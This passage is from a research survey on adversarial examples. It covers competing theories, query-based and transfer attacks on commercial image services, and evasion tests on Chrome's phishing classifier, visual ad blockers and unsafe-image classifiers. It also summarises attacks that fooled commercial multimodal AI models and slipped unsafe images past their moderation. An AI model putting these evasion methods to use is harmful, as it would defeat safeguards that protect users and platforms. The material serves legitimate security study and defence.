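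Preetum Nakkiran's reply limits the theory further. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their experiments do not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category.

### What people see

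Under this theory, whether a classification counts as a mistake depends partly on human judgement. If the faint texture really does predict "cat", the network is using good evidence that people happen to ignore. People still recognise the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found their altered images nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported that people can easily read digits after changes of 64 grey levels.

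Naming a picture correctly is a coarse test, though. A perturbation could make a dog look slightly more like a cat without making anybody call it one, and neither group measured that effect.

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the images that networks confidently assign to a class. Those that ordinary networks called "cat" or "truck" looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the classes with the fewest dimensions. Robust networks may therefore rely more on patterns that people also use, though the researchers judged the images by eye and did not test any participants.

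### Features that overlap

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more concepts if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because any one image activates few of the concepts.

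An attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose the "ostrich" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. Activating one of them by 0.05 raises "ostrich" by 0.005, but activating all 100 by that amount raises it by 0.5. This is the linearity argument applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and attacks generally did more damage, though the damage dipped when a network stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacks made them store fewer features. Nobody can yet directly control superposition (storing more features than there are units) in a full-sized network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton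 and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's outputs into separate features, on an image network called ResNet18. The autoencoders worked better on versions of the network that resisted attack, which suggests that features overlap less in those versions. A repeated-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

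*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the correct label can be computed after any perturbation. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer units, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction calculated from the overlaps between features, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

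The match was weaker on photographs. In CIFAR-10 networks with two units before the ten outputs, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other labels with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap in the last layer therefore can't be the whole cause, and Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

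Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition could explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. Linear classifiers are a serious problem for that view, because they can be fooled even though they have no hidden layer in which to pack extra features. One linear model that classified digits as 3s or 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent, which Goodfellow and colleagues raised to 99 percent with adversarial examples.

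### Predictions about transfer and training

The explanations lead to different expectations for an attacker who works on a substitute model, and for a developer who wants to train the weakness away:

| Explanation | Should examples transfer? | What would training have to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | No obvious reason why | Limit how much each layer can stretch a change |
| Linearity | Yes, if the models learn similar weights | Produce less linear models |
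| Geometry | No prediction, since it doesn't fix where the errors lie | Remove almost every error; useless if the classes are spread widely enough |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if the models learn from similar data | Stop the model from using fragile patterns |
| Superposition | Yes, if the models arrange their features alike | Store fewer features per unit |

Transfer counts against the pocket theory, and there is some evidence for each of the other theories that predict it. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear model and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3 percent. This suggests that much of the shared error comes from linear behavior, though the researchers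 accept that linearity doesn't explain all of it.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. Transferred examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the perturbations. Nakkiran's examples, from which a network learned nothing, did not transfer. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the transfer rate rose from 5 percent when the features varied independently to 98 percent when correlations in the data forced every network to arrange the features in nearly the same way.

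It is hard to choose between the theories from these results, because similar training data would give two models similar weights, similar fragile features and similar overlaps. Under any of the theories, keeping a filter's weights secret offers limited protection if an attacker can train a substitute on similar pictures.

Only the strongest geometric result would mean that training can't fix the weakness, and real images don't seem to meet its conditions. Ilyas and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network on them in the usual way. The new network resisted attacks on ordinary pictures much better than a standard network did. However, they needed a robust network to make the pictures.

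Making a network more robust may also make it less accurate. A network that stops using fragile but useful patterns has less evidence, so a filter might block more harmless images or miss more harmful ones even when nobody is attacking it. This loss isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust, though ordinary training doesn't find that classifier. If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, storing fewer features per unit would reduce how many features the network can hold, but a larger network might make up for this.

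The usual penalty on large weights made spam filters harder to evade, but it may not help image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made an image network represent its features in fewer dimensions. The correlation between the overlap between features and the attacks' side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The experiment measured the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

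Training classifiers against attacks has made them less vulnerable but not immune. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined still misclassified 29 percent of test images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

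## Laboratory attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

Most operators keep their filter on their own servers, so an attacker can't compute its gradient directly. The attacker can instead compute the gradient of a surrogate model and hope that the altered input also fools the target, as it often did in the 2013 experiments on PDF detectors. This transfer attack may need only one upload, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) says such attacks are popular partly because they arouse no suspicion. The attacker can also send altered inputs to the target and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which takes many queries but provides information about the target itself.

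### Estimating a gradient from answers

Suppose the three-pixel filter from the first section runs on a remote server that returns only a score. The image (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) scores 1.1. The attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and gets 1.12, then darkens the original pixel by 0.01 and gets 1.08. Dividing the 0.04 difference in score by the 0.02 difference in brightness gives 2, the weight of the first pixel. The attacker can find the other two weights with four more queries.

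This method, known as finite differences, takes too many queries to be practical for a photograph. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) put the number at 536,406 for Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images. That is two queries for each colour value (2 × 299 × 299 × 3). Changing each value in only one direction would halve the number, but the attacker would have to repeat the queries at every step.

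Their solution is to test random patterns that cover the whole picture. In the three-pixel example, adding a little of the pattern (+1, +1, −1) lowers the score by 3 per unit, because 2 − 1 − 4 = −3. The attacker now knows that the pattern helps, though not which pixel is responsible. With n patterns u₁ to uₙ, the estimated gradient is

(1/(2nσ)) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

F is the score, and σ is a small number that sets how strongly the attacker applies each pattern. A pattern that changes the score a lot gets a large weight in the sum.

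*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reports that each estimate takes 100 queries, enough for 50 patterns. The estimate is poor. Its similarity to the true gradient is typically about √(50/268,203), or 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match. But each step only has to improve the score, and the attacker can take a hundred such steps with far fewer queries than one exact gradient requires.

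*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) simplified the search further. Its program picks a random direction and either adds it to the image or subtracts it. The program is fewer than 20 lines long, but it still needs a numerical score from the model.

### The price of hiding the score

Ilyas and colleagues measured how the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the model returns. They tried to make Inception v3 give each picture a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 13 grey levels).

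| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model reports only its top label, the attacker gets no feedback on the desired label until the model ranks that label first. The attack therefore starts with a picture that already has the desired label, such as a picture of a dog, and gradually moves it towards the original photograph while keeping the label. Because the model reports no probabilities, the attacker needs a substitute score. They use 50 queries per score, each on a copy of the image with slight random noise added, and count how many copies keep the desired label. The count tends to be higher for images farther from the decision boundary.

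Hiding the scores thus meant that the attack needed more than 200 times as many queries. At the time, Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its unsafe-image filter after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone. Clarifai's filter returned probabilities, so its customers could use the cheaper attack. Evading a filter with two classes may also take fewer queries, because the attacker doesn't have to reach one particular label out of a thousand.

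### The first attacks on commercial services

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked services that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing the model. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to one such service, MetaMind, which trained a network that was about 95 percent accurate. They then attacked the network while seeing only the labels it returned.

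The attacker started with 150 other digits, had MetaMind label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. To find more informative examples, they changed every digit by 0.1 per pixel in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output, and had MetaMind label the results. Each round doubled the collection. After six rounds, or about 9,600 queries, the surrogate still misread almost a fifth of the test digits. Even so, MetaMind's network misread 84.24 percent of the images made by applying the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate. It misread 78.72 percent of those made with a second surrogate, which took 6,400 queries and started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

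With 800 queries, the attack succeeded 96.19 percent of the time against a similar service from Amazon and 88.94 percent of the time against one from Google. Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, a linear classifier, so the method does not require the target to be a neural network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found that adversarial examples also transferred between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines.

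These high rates are weak evidence about commercial image recognition, since all three services had learned from simple digits that the researchers supplied. The changes were also large, at 0.3 per pixel or about 77 grey levels. Papernot and colleagues fooled their own digit network 22 percent of the time with a change of 0.25 and 85 percent of the time with 0.5.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked a harder target, Clarifai's own model for labelling photographs. They did not know its design or training data, and its labels differed from those of their surrogate models. They sent it 400 altered photographs, which they had made without using any of its answers.

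Liu and colleagues designed half of the photographs to receive a specific wrong label. They made 100 of these with a single surrogate and 100 with an ensemble of four networks. For the ensemble, they raised the average probability that the four networks gave the desired label. They reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

| Surrogate | Clarifai's labels were irrelevant to the picture | Labels were close to the desired one | Typical change (root mean square) |
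|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 57% | 2% | 24 grey levels |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% | 31 grey levels |

The researchers judged the labels themselves. Most of the 200 images meant to cause any wrong label also succeeded. But these changes are more than ten times as large as the 1.7 grey levels that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet directly. Liu and colleagues could also fool a surrogate with changes below 2 grey levels, but those images transferred poorly.

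They also found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. This counts against the simplest version of the linearity theory, in which examples transfer because models learn similar weights. But in the one example they plotted, the five networks' boundaries around the correct label lined up well, so a large enough step along one network's gradient made all five misclassify the image.

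Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision by querying it. The service returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores. They changed each pixel value in a photograph of two skiers by up to a tenth of its range, about 26 grey levels, and the service labelled it "dog". *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, describes a test closer to filter evasion. They altered a photograph of a rifle to lower the highest score among all gun-related labels. Each test used one photograph, so neither gives a success rate, and the papers don't state the number of queries.

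Juuti and colleagues estimated that the skier image had taken about 20,000 queries, which would have cost $26 at 2019 prices. By March 2019, Google had retrained its model and the image no longer worked. Juuti and colleagues made a new one by taking gradients from surrogate models and querying Google's model only to check progress. This took about 500 queries and cost $0.60.

Later work needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models and changed Google's top label for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries and a limit of 12 grey levels. Changing the top label is an easy standard to meet, since a change from "dog" to "mammal" would count as a success.

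### Transfer under realistic conditions

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings, applied each to the same 200 photographs, and sent the results to four commercial services. No pixel value changed by more than 0.1. To avoid counting trivial changes of wording as successful attacks, they reviewed each service's answers by hand and listed the acceptable labels for each picture.

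| Service | Wrong answers, average of computed attacks | Gave the surrogate's wrong label | Wrong answers, selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages in the first two columns are for an attacker who picks a method at random, and an attacker who chooses well can do better. The fast gradient sign method with Mao and colleagues' best surrogate would give about 45 percent wrong answers on Google and 29 percent on Amazon, according to the sum of the effects they estimated for each component. Attacks that search for the smallest possible change, including the one from 2013, transferred worst, probably because they stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

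For the last column, the researchers raised or lowered every value by 0.1 at random and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This worked better than the average computed attack, which is bad news for the operators because it requires no gradient. It also suggests that many of the errors came from the amount of noise rather than from a subtle weakness that the models share. The rates include any mistakes that the services would have made on the unaltered photographs.

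Mao and colleagues also attacked three services that classified faces as male or female. Like a web filter, these services choose between two answers. The average success rate ranged from 2.8 to 11.7 percent, depending on the service and on whether it mistook male faces for female or female faces for male.

### Models that handle images and text

Transfer attacks have become much more effective against the general-purpose models that now do some filtering. These models convert a picture into an internal representation before generating text about it. An attacker can get a similar representation from CLIP, a family of openly available models trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker alters a picture until its CLIP representation resembles that of a different picture the attacker has chosen.

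*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made its attack images using three CLIP models as surrogates, without querying the targets. On average across ten commercial models, 77.1 percent of the attacks made the model respond as if it had been shown the chosen picture. The rate was 77.2 percent for GPT-5.4, 81.6 percent for Claude 4.6 and 80.9 percent for Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2 and 44.0 percent with the same surrogates, so the gain came from the method.

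Earlier attacks matched only the output of CLIP's last layer. Nie and colleagues match several late layers, switch off random parts of the surrogates during the search, and penalise changes that work on some surrogates but not on others. All three steps discourage changes that depend on the quirks of one model. Giving the target more time to reason did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes made it more effective. Nie and colleagues also report that unsafe images passed content moderation.

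The difference from Mao and colleagues' results probably has much to do with the surrogates. Theirs learned to classify ten kinds of object from about 5,000 photographs, while CLIP learned from huge collections of captioned pictures. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with two openly available models that handle images and text, and found that the models' late layers represented pictures similarly. With free models of this quality, an attacker has less need for the target's training data.

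Keeping a model secret still makes attacks somewhat less successful. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested two attacks on chosen objects in 100 photographs, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Their success was about 20 and 30 percent lower on commercial versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude than in tests where the attacker knew part of the model. An attacker can make up for some of this by querying the target model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes attacks that use the target's text responses to guide changes to the image but compute all gradients on surrogate models.

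### What gets in the attacker's way

A general recognition service may have thousands of labels that it doesn't publish. Amazon's service labeled a picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7 percent confidence and "Baseball" with 78.9 percent, so an attacker who suppressed only "Baseball" would have achieved little. Attackers have less of this problem with a web filter, which usually has a few categories that the operator announces in its rules.

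Making a model give a particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. In tests between ImageNet networks, Liu and colleagues got the desired label to transfer at most 4 percent of the time from a single surrogate model, and 11 to 46 percent of the time from an ensemble. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter normally doesn't care which harmless label it receives.

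**Resizing.** A filter that shrinks a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel out a perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next. Juuti and colleagues made adversarial images of 224 by 224 pixels to fool four networks. With a single attempt per image, they succeeded 47 to 58 percent of the time on three networks that take images of that size, but only 12 percent on Inception v3, which enlarges pictures to 299 by 299. They attribute the lower rate to resizing, but the other three networks also had close relatives among the surrogates, the models used to make the images, and Inception v3 had none. Adding one relative of another target, VGG16, to the surrogates raised the success rate on VGG16 from 21 to 41 percent, so resizing may explain only part of the difference.

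**Compression and other processing.** Many sites compress uploaded pictures, which discards some of the fine detail that perturbations consist of. An attacker can look for a change that works on average across many processed versions of the image, but this takes many queries if each version has to be tested on the target. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues made ten images that still fooled Inception v3 after rotations of up to 30 degrees. They needed an average of 3.78 million queries, about 150 times as many as for ordinary adversarial images, and allowed the change to be twice as large. The same averaging on a surrogate model requires only computing time.

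A query limit offers little protection against an attacker with good surrogates. Papernot and colleagues cut their queries from 6,400 to 2,000 by expanding only a random sample of their digits in later rounds, with almost no loss of success against Amazon's model. They also point out that several users could share the querying, which would make the attack harder to detect. Juuti and colleagues used surrogates for the gradient and succeeded on 75 to 96 percent of images with a budget of 1,000 queries, typically needing fewer than 15. Estimating the gradient from queries alone never succeeded within that budget.

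### How much secrecy protects

Keeping a filter's weights secret gives little protection if anyone can buy access to the same filter, because an attacker can test images in private for a few dollars and upload only the one that works. It gives even less when the filter runs on the user's own computer, as a browser's phishing detector can, because the attacker may be able to extract the model.

A filter that one site built for itself and doesn't sell is harder to attack. An uploader gets no scores, and without them Ilyas and colleagues needed 2.7 million queries. Each query would be an upload, and the filter would block many of them. If it blocked half and the site closed an account after ten violations, the attacker would use up 135,000 accounts on one picture. The researchers in these experiments used services that answer any paying customer, or models on their own machines, and nobody reviewed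 their uploads or penalized them for failed attempts.

Transfer attacks avoid the queries, but each upload may fail, and retrying is of limited help. When Juuti and colleagues kept sending further versions of the same transfer attack to Inception v3, the success rate rose from 12 percent on the first try to only 26 percent within 1,000 queries. Images that fail tend to keep failing, so an attacker who can choose among many images is better off than one who needs a particular image to get through.

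The published prices also leave out most of the attacker's costs, because they cover queries but not a skilled person's time, the accounts, or the work of starting again after the operator retrains the filter. The equipment need not be expensive, since Juuti and colleagues ran their surrogates on a single consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Unlike a list of good words, a perturbation from the query attacks described here works for only one image. The attacker could recover some of the cost by posting that image repeatedly, until someone reported it and the site added its hash to the list of known pictures.

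## Tests of phishing, advertising and image-safety filters

Google's Chrome browser checks pages for phishing on the user's own computer, so anyone can study the filter by installing Chrome. In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues examined the filter's newest component, an image classifier, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They got all 135 phishing pages they tested past the classifier.

Chrome checks a page in three stages. Before requesting the page, it looks for a hash of the address in a blocklist of known phishing sites. Once the page starts to load, a linear classifier adds up weights for features of the address, the page's code and its words. The image classifier then assesses the page's appearance. Miao and colleagues found that a method from a 2016 study, which three of them had worked on, still evaded the linear classifier, so they concentrated on the image classifier.

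### A page shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels

Chrome takes a screenshot of the page and shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, each pixel in the smaller image replaces 900 original pixels, so ordinary text disappears and the classifier relies mostly on colours and layout. Chrome then enlarges the image to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the network accepts, which adds no detail.

The network outputs 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing page. Google doesn't disclose what the kinds are. Miao and colleagues infer from the scores that each kind may represent a commonly imitated site, such as Microsoft, Netflix or Facebook. A page counts as potential phishing if its score for any kind exceeds that kind's threshold.

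Resizing can stop an adversarial image from working, as it may have done in the transfer attacks on Inception v3. It gave little protection here because the researchers knew exactly how Chrome shrinks a page and could account for it. The model is a file of about 3 megabytes. Google had stripped it down to run on less powerful hardware, which removed the functions for computing gradients, but the researchers restored them.

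The 135 pages came from two public collections of phishing sites and included only pages that the image classifier had caught. The classifier caught none of them after they were altered. Preparing each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a computer without a graphics card.

A phishing page also has to look normal to its victim. Miao and colleagues showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located a change on 34 percent of the altered pages and wrongly reported one on 33 percent of the originals. An answer counted as correct only if it marked a place that had been changed and none that hadn't, so the students may have noticed something odd about more of the altered pages. But they had been asked to look for abnormalities, which victims don't normally do.

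The test did not involve Chrome's blocklist or any later inspection by Google, because the researchers kept the altered pages on a local server to prevent leaks. They modified Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, to classify local pages. Of the 135 pages, 20 also had to get past the linear classifier, and added words helped them do so, as in the good-word attacks on spam filters.

Two simple remedies worked well against the same attack. When the researchers retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it caught the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots with a noise filter, without retraining, caught 92 of the 135. Miao and colleagues did not attack the improved classifiers again or report how many harmless pages those classifiers would block.

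### How much Chrome catches without an attack

The classifier had already caught all 135 pages, so the test doesn't show how much phishing Chrome detects. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) puts the detection rate of Chrome's in-browser detector at 14 percent. The figure comes from *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), for which Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues followed the detector for three years and tested it on confirmed phishing sites.

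The 14 percent detection rate is for Chrome's classifier that uses a page's address, code and words, and excludes its image classifier. It is also unclear when the rate was measured. In one passage, Pourmohamad and colleagues give it for May 2020, when they visited 300 phishing sites. Chrome classified only 66 percent of them and recognised 14 percent of those, or about 9 percent of the total. But a chart caption in the same paper gives a miss rate of 96 percent for that month, and another passage seems to give 14 percent as the rate for the newest version, up from 2 percent. Each version in that comparison was tested on 100 sites, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 8 to 22 percent.

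The figure is therefore a fair description of one part of Chrome's detector some years ago, but not of the whole detector in 2026. It still matters for judging the threat from adversarial examples, because if that classifier missed most ordinary phishing pages, most phishers had no need to disguise their pages from it.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh report that their browser extension detected 91.4 percent of new phishing sites. It runs a small language model on the parts of a page's code that matter most, such as forms and links. The 91.4 and 14 percent figures are only loosely comparable, because the two tests used different sites from different years. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also tried 16 kinds of evasion against the model, then patched and retested it. The extension is open source, so an attacker can study it as closely as Chrome's model.

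### What shipping the model changes

When one of Chrome's local classifiers flags a page, Chrome reports the page to Google, which may add it to a blocklist that Firefox and Safari also use. An attacker who fools the classifier therefore also prevents a report that could have protected other people.

Pourmohamad and colleagues tested this by setting up harmless copies of phishing pages and visiting them in Chrome. Google blocked 310 of the 315 pages that the researchers reported to it directly in May 2020. The table shows how many of the unreported pages were added to the blocklist within a week. Cloaking means showing the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless to security companies.

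| Unreported test pages | Blocked, May 2020 | Blocked, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Login page without cloaking | 0 of 105 | 57 of 105 |
| Login page with cloaking | 1 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Page without a login form | Not tested | 0 of 70 |

The researchers had told Google about the weakness in February 2021, and Google replied that it was working on improvements. By April 2023 Google had added the image classifier, and just over half of the uncloaked login pages reached the blocklist. Blocking was still slow, with no pages blocked in the first half hour and about 10 percent in the first hour. These measurements were made before Miao and colleagues published their attack, so they can't show whether Google responded to it.

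A model inside the browser classifies the page the victim receives, even if the phisher shows Google's crawlers a different one. The cloaked pages in the experiment still stayed off the blocklist, perhaps because Google's servers check a reported page themselves before blocking it.

The disadvantage is that the attacker can test altered pages in private, with no fee, query limit or record of failed attempts. The detector also has to be small and fast. Chrome allows half a second to extract a page's features and doesn't classify the page if extraction takes longer. A third of the sites in the May 2020 test went unclassified for several reasons, including this time limit and technical faults such as a model that failed to load.

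Google can replace its models and thresholds without releasing a new version of the browser. A page altered to fool one model may not fool its replacement, but the attacker can download the replacement too.

### Comparing a page with known brands

Some researchers detect phishing differently, by identifying the company a page claims to belong to and checking whether the page's address is really that company's. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) attacked two such research systems, PhishIntention and its extension DynaPhish, in tests on stored pages.

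The systems start with a network that finds logos, buttons and input fields in a screenshot. Another network turns the logo into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for 3,061 known logos. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

where each 5 is the length of a list. The threshold is 0.87, so this is a match. If the page's address doesn't belong to the matching brand, the system reports phishing. An attacker who alters the logo so that its list becomes (5, 0) lowers the similarity to 0.80, and the system no longer recognises the brand.

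If a page has no recognised logo, a third network checks whether it asks for a password. If it does, DynaPhish tries to log in with random details. A genuine site would reject them, so a page that accepts them is probably phishing.

The developers had reported that attacks on the networks almost never succeeded. They had replaced a sloping function inside the networks with a step function, whose flat steps give an attacker no useful gradient. Roh and colleagues kept the step function but computed gradients using the slope of the original function. With changes of up to 16 grey levels, 88 percent of phishing pages with a logo then got past the logo comparison. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, flat regions had also made neural networks look stronger than they were.

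Fooling one network need not fool the whole system, so Roh and colleagues also attacked the full chain:

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Phishing pages caught before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every object on the page | The object finder | 76% | 3% |
| Fool the logo and password-page networks together | Both networks | 78% | 33% |
| Cover half the width of the logo | None | 79% | 48% |

Attacking the object finder worked best because the later stages depend on its output. The password-page network relies mostly on where the logo, fields and buttons are. It still recognised a login page when the researchers gave it only the outlines of these objects on a blank background. If the object finder detects nothing, the password-page network has almost no information to use. Adding more networks to a filter therefore gives limited protection if they all depend on the same network's output.

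The crude attack in the last row needs no gradient, but the victim sees a damaged logo. Its success also depended on the shape of the cover. A strip across the full width of the logo, half as tall, reduced detection only to 74 percent.

Roh and colleagues left out DynaPhish's search for login pages behind other pages, and assumed that its test with random login details always worked, which favoured the detector. Against the attack on the logo network, a slight blur raised the share of altered logos detected from 1.5 to 73 percent. As with the noise filter for Chrome, the attack was not designed to counter the blur.

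### Advertisements and errors in both directions

A phisher gains only when a filter misses something, but opponents of an ad blocker can also gain when it blocks too much. Traditional ad blockers use lists of addresses and code patterns, which publishers can evade by rewriting their pages. Visual ad blockers look for what a person would recognise as an advertisement, such as the picture itself or the small logo that marks it as an ad.

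In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) attacked seven visual ad detectors and succeeded against all of them. A visual ad blocker runs on the user's machine, so a publisher or advertising network can study it, just as an attacker can study Chrome's phishing detector. The simplest attack alters an advertisement so that the blocker does not detect it.

Other attacks cause false positives. A publisher can detect a visitor's ad blocker by planting harmless content that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement and checking whether it is removed. In another demonstration, an altered image in one Facebook user's post made the blocker remove a different user's post. Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because a lower threshold makes advertisements harder to disguise but harmless content easier to pass off as an advertisement.

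### Image-safety classifiers

Filters for unsafe images have to handle more varied content. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some made by AI image generators. The images were each labelled safe or unsafe and covered 11 categories of harm.

Five of the eight models tested were small ones built to detect unsafe images. They include NudeNet, which detects nudity; the filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion; and Q16 and NSFW_Detector, which the organisation LAION used to screen its public image collections. The other three were LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which are general models that accept both images and text.

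Even without an attack, the results were uneven. Qu and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.71. It scored 0.85 on sexual images but only 0.42 on hateful ones, where it missed 14 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 43 percent of the safe ones. Classifying 1,000 images took 50 minutes and cost about $20, which is too expensive for a site with millions of uploads. Some of the small classifiers, trained only on real-world images, often missed nudity or violence in paintings and in grids of several pictures. Both kinds of image are common among AI-generated images, so an uploader could get past these filters unintentionally.

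Qu and colleagues had full access to the models they attacked. They used images that each classifier had judged correctly and changed no pixel value by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. The table shows how often each classifier still classified images from the web correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small gradient steps, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors did.

| Classifier | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
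|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 41.7% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 50.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.3% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 29.9% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 56.3% |

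The averages Qu and colleagues use to compare the classifiers make them look much more secure than they are. A quarter of each average comes from random noise, which is hardly an attack. A real attacker would choose the method that works best, and PGD reduced the accuracy of all five small classifiers to almost zero. The averages also combine results for unsafe images made to look safe and safe images made to look unsafe, so they don't give the success rate for evasion alone.

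LLaVA and InstructBLIP resisted the attacks better, but their robustness figures are probably too high as well. These models answer in words, so an attack has to make them give a particular reply, which is harder than changing a single score. DeepFool was more effective against them than PGD, which is usually the stronger method. This suggests that the PGD attack was weaker than it could have been.

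The same doubt applies to PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained further on their labelled images. It still classified about 93 percent of test images correctly under PGD attack, although its training included no adversarial examples. The extra training may have made the model more robust, or it may only have made PGD less effective.

They could not attack GPT-4V this way because OpenAI does not give access to its gradients. Withholding gradients gives commercial models only limited protection, since transfer attacks by Nie and colleagues in 2026 fooled much newer ones without that access.

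### A filter that compares instead of classifying

Some image filters don't rely on a classifier of this kind. In *(Can't) Picture This*, Knockel, Ruan and colleagues (2018) at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab worked out how the Chinese app WeChat censors pictures. They had no access to its servers, so they posted altered images and checked which ones disappeared.

They found two filters. One extracts the text in a picture and blocks the picture if the text is politically sensitive. The other blocks a picture if it looks similar enough to an image on a blacklist. This second filter has more in common with hash matching than with NudeNet, because it does not use a trained model to decide what a new picture shows.

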